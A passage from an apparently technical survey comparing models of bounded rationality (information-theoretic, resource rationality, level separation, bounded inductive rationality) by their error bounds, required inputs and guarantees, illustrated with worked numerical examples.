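| 5 | 0.7% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.0005 |

The expected loss is small when Δ is small, because little is at stake, and when Δ is large, because the agent rarely chooses wrongly. It peaks at about 0.28T, when Δ ≈ 1.28T. On average, then, the agent meets an ε-bound of 0.28T whatever the two actions are worth. Individual choices can still exceed the bound. When Δ = 5, about one choice in 150 loses the full 5. Definition 3 applies to the action the agent actually takes, so it would allow that choice only with a tolerance of at least 5.

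The figure of 0.28T also holds only for two actions. With 1,000 actions, of which 999 are equally bad, the expected loss can reach about 4.4T. Both figures are for a single decision. If the agent chooses between two actions at every step and γ is 0.99, its expected losses can add up to 28T, so T has to be below about 0.036 to keep the expected total loss below 1.

A search procedure can produce exactly these probabilities. The agent draws an option at random from Q and accepts it with probability e^(α(U(x) − U*)), where U* is a target at least as high as the value of the best option. If it rejects the option, it draws again. The number of draws depends on the share of good options, not on their total number, so the procedure can be practical even with a million options. But it is efficient only if the target is close to the best available value. In the machine example, the options are worth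 59 and 59.4. With T = 1 and a target of 59.4, the agent needs about 1.2 draws on average. If it knows only that no option can be worth more than 100 and uses 100 as its target, it needs about 5 × 10¹⁷ draws.

### Deciding how much to think

An agent that includes the cost of thinking in its calculation maximises U − C instead of U, where C is the cost of evaluating an option. Ortega and colleagues point out that this is another problem of perfect optimisation with a different objective. Solving it also takes thought, which has its own cost, and so on without end. The new problem is usually harder than the original.

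They avoid the regress by supposing that the agent tries to maximise U without reasoning about its own limits, and is interrupted at a point it could not foresee. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) explains that such a planner appears from outside to maximise free energy, although it never calculates the penalty on information. Russell and Subramanian leave the problem to the designer, who optimises the program before the agent runs. Lieder and Griffiths leave it to evolution, learning and development, which in their view have already given people good heuristics for most decisions. In each case the agent avoids the regress because it doesn't have to solve the larger problem itself, though a designer who wants the best program still has to decide how long to look for it.

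Thorstad asks instead which problem a bounded agent faces. Somebody saving for retirement can choose an amount, a method for choosing the amount, or a way to choose that method. Some theorists extend this series until adding another level makes no difference, then call whatever follows from the solution rational. Others prove that, from some level on, further deliberation always leads to the same action. Jon Elster proposed stopping at some level and satisficing. Thorstad replies that satisficing doesn't end the regress, because the agent can also deliberate about where to set the aspiration level and in what order to search.

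His own proposal, level separation, is to judge actions and ways of deliberating separately. An action is rational if no available action has higher expected utility, and a way of deliberating is rational if no available alternative has higher expected utility after accounting for the time and effort it takes. The two judgements can differ. For example, many people who read that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and that the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, conclude that the ball costs 10 cents, when it actually costs 5. Their answer is irrational, but their habit of accepting quick answers without checking may be rational, since double-checking everything would take too much effort.

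In the machine example, suppose that a quick estimate leads the agent to keep the old machine, and that the calculation showing replacement is better would lose the agent 1. A bound on ε concerns the action, which is wrong here because keeping the machine loses 0.4. The quick estimate is still the right method by the standard of resource rationality, because the calculation would lose more than it gained.

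Level separation removes the need for one solution that covers every level, but it is less helpful to an agent that has to decide when to stop thinking. Thorstad suggests that people face only the first few levels, and that they often decide when to think again by noticing a feeling of doubt instead of reasoning about their own reasoning.

### Learning which methods keep their promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, set a standard that agents can meet without solving any problem perfectly. They begin with a choice between 0.6 for certain and a bet that pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Standard theory requires the agent to work out the digit, which is almost certainly impossible in practice. If nobody can predict such digits better than chance, the sensible choice is the 0.6.

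Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates the reward, between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those it can compute within a certain time. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is boundedly rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
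- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendations, and the total reward in those tests falls further and further below what the hypothesis promised.

Suppose that each decision is between a known amount *x* and a bet on a new digit of π that pays 0.5 on average. One hypothesis always recommends taking *x* and predicts a reward of *x*. This prediction is always correct, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least *x*. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and predicts a reward of 0.49. The bet pays more than that on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis either. The same is true for any prediction below 0.5. The agent's long-run estimates must therefore be at least *x* or 0.5, whichever is higher, and its average reward must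 match them. So it must almost always take *x* when *x* is above 0.5 and the bet when *x* is below 0.5.

The agent can learn this behaviour by holding an auction before each decision. The highest-bidding hypothesis makes the choice, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that bid too much run out of money, but each receives a small allowance that gives it further chances. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such an agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

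They also prove that if an option is guaranteed to give at least a certain reward, and the agent can identify it efficiently, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that high. The same is true of options whose rewards look random to anyone with the agent's computing power. But these guarantees hold only in the limit. An agent that gets no reward for 1,000 steps and the maximum reward ever after satisfies them, yet with γ = 0.99 its value at the first step is 0.004 out of 100. Conversely, an agent that is only ε-optimal from the start can still fail later.

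The standard also covers only the reward from the current decision and leaves out effects on later ones. It would need to be extended to apply to the long-term planning that the four deviations are about.

### Inputs, predictions and guarantees

The models differ in what a user must supply and what they deliver in return.

| Model | What causes the errors | What the user must supply | Which errors it predicts | What it guarantees |
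|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four deviations | not specified | a limit on each error | any within the limits | a maximum loss in any environment |
| Satisficing | an early end to the search | aspiration level and order of search | missing better options | a satisfactory option, if the search finds one |
| Bounded optimality | the machine's speed and memory | machine, environments and utility function | those of the best program | the best result the machine can achieve |
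| Resource rationality | the cost of thinking | mental operations, their costs and the environment | specific biases | none for actual people |
| Information-theoretic | the price of information | initial choice probabilities and temperature | random ones, with costly errors rarer | a limit on the average loss |
| Bounded inductive rationality | limited computing time | a set of hypotheses | none at any particular time | average reward in the long run |

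More specific predictions generally require more specific inputs. A resource-rational model can explain why somebody overestimates the danger of flying, but only after a researcher has decided which mental operations the person can perform and how much time or effort each one takes. Tětek and colleagues need only an upper limit on each error. Their bounds then hold even in environments that nobody has described, but the limit doesn't determine which errors occur.

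A designer can combine the two approaches by using a model of limited thinking to estimate ε. The searcher with an inspection cost of 0.5 has a tolerance of 10 for a single choice. If it faced a new such choice at every step, with γ = 0.99, the possible shortfalls would add up to more than the ceiling of 100, so the guarantee would be useless. Limiting the total loss to 1 would require a tolerance of 0.01 per decision, and the agent would have to inspect about 10,000 options each time.

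The same method can account for false beliefs that come from unfinished calculations, and for impatience when an agent discounts because planning far ahead is too hard. It cannot provide a limit on misalignment, because all these models take the utility function as given, and an agent that makes the best possible use of its computing power may still pursue the wrong goal.
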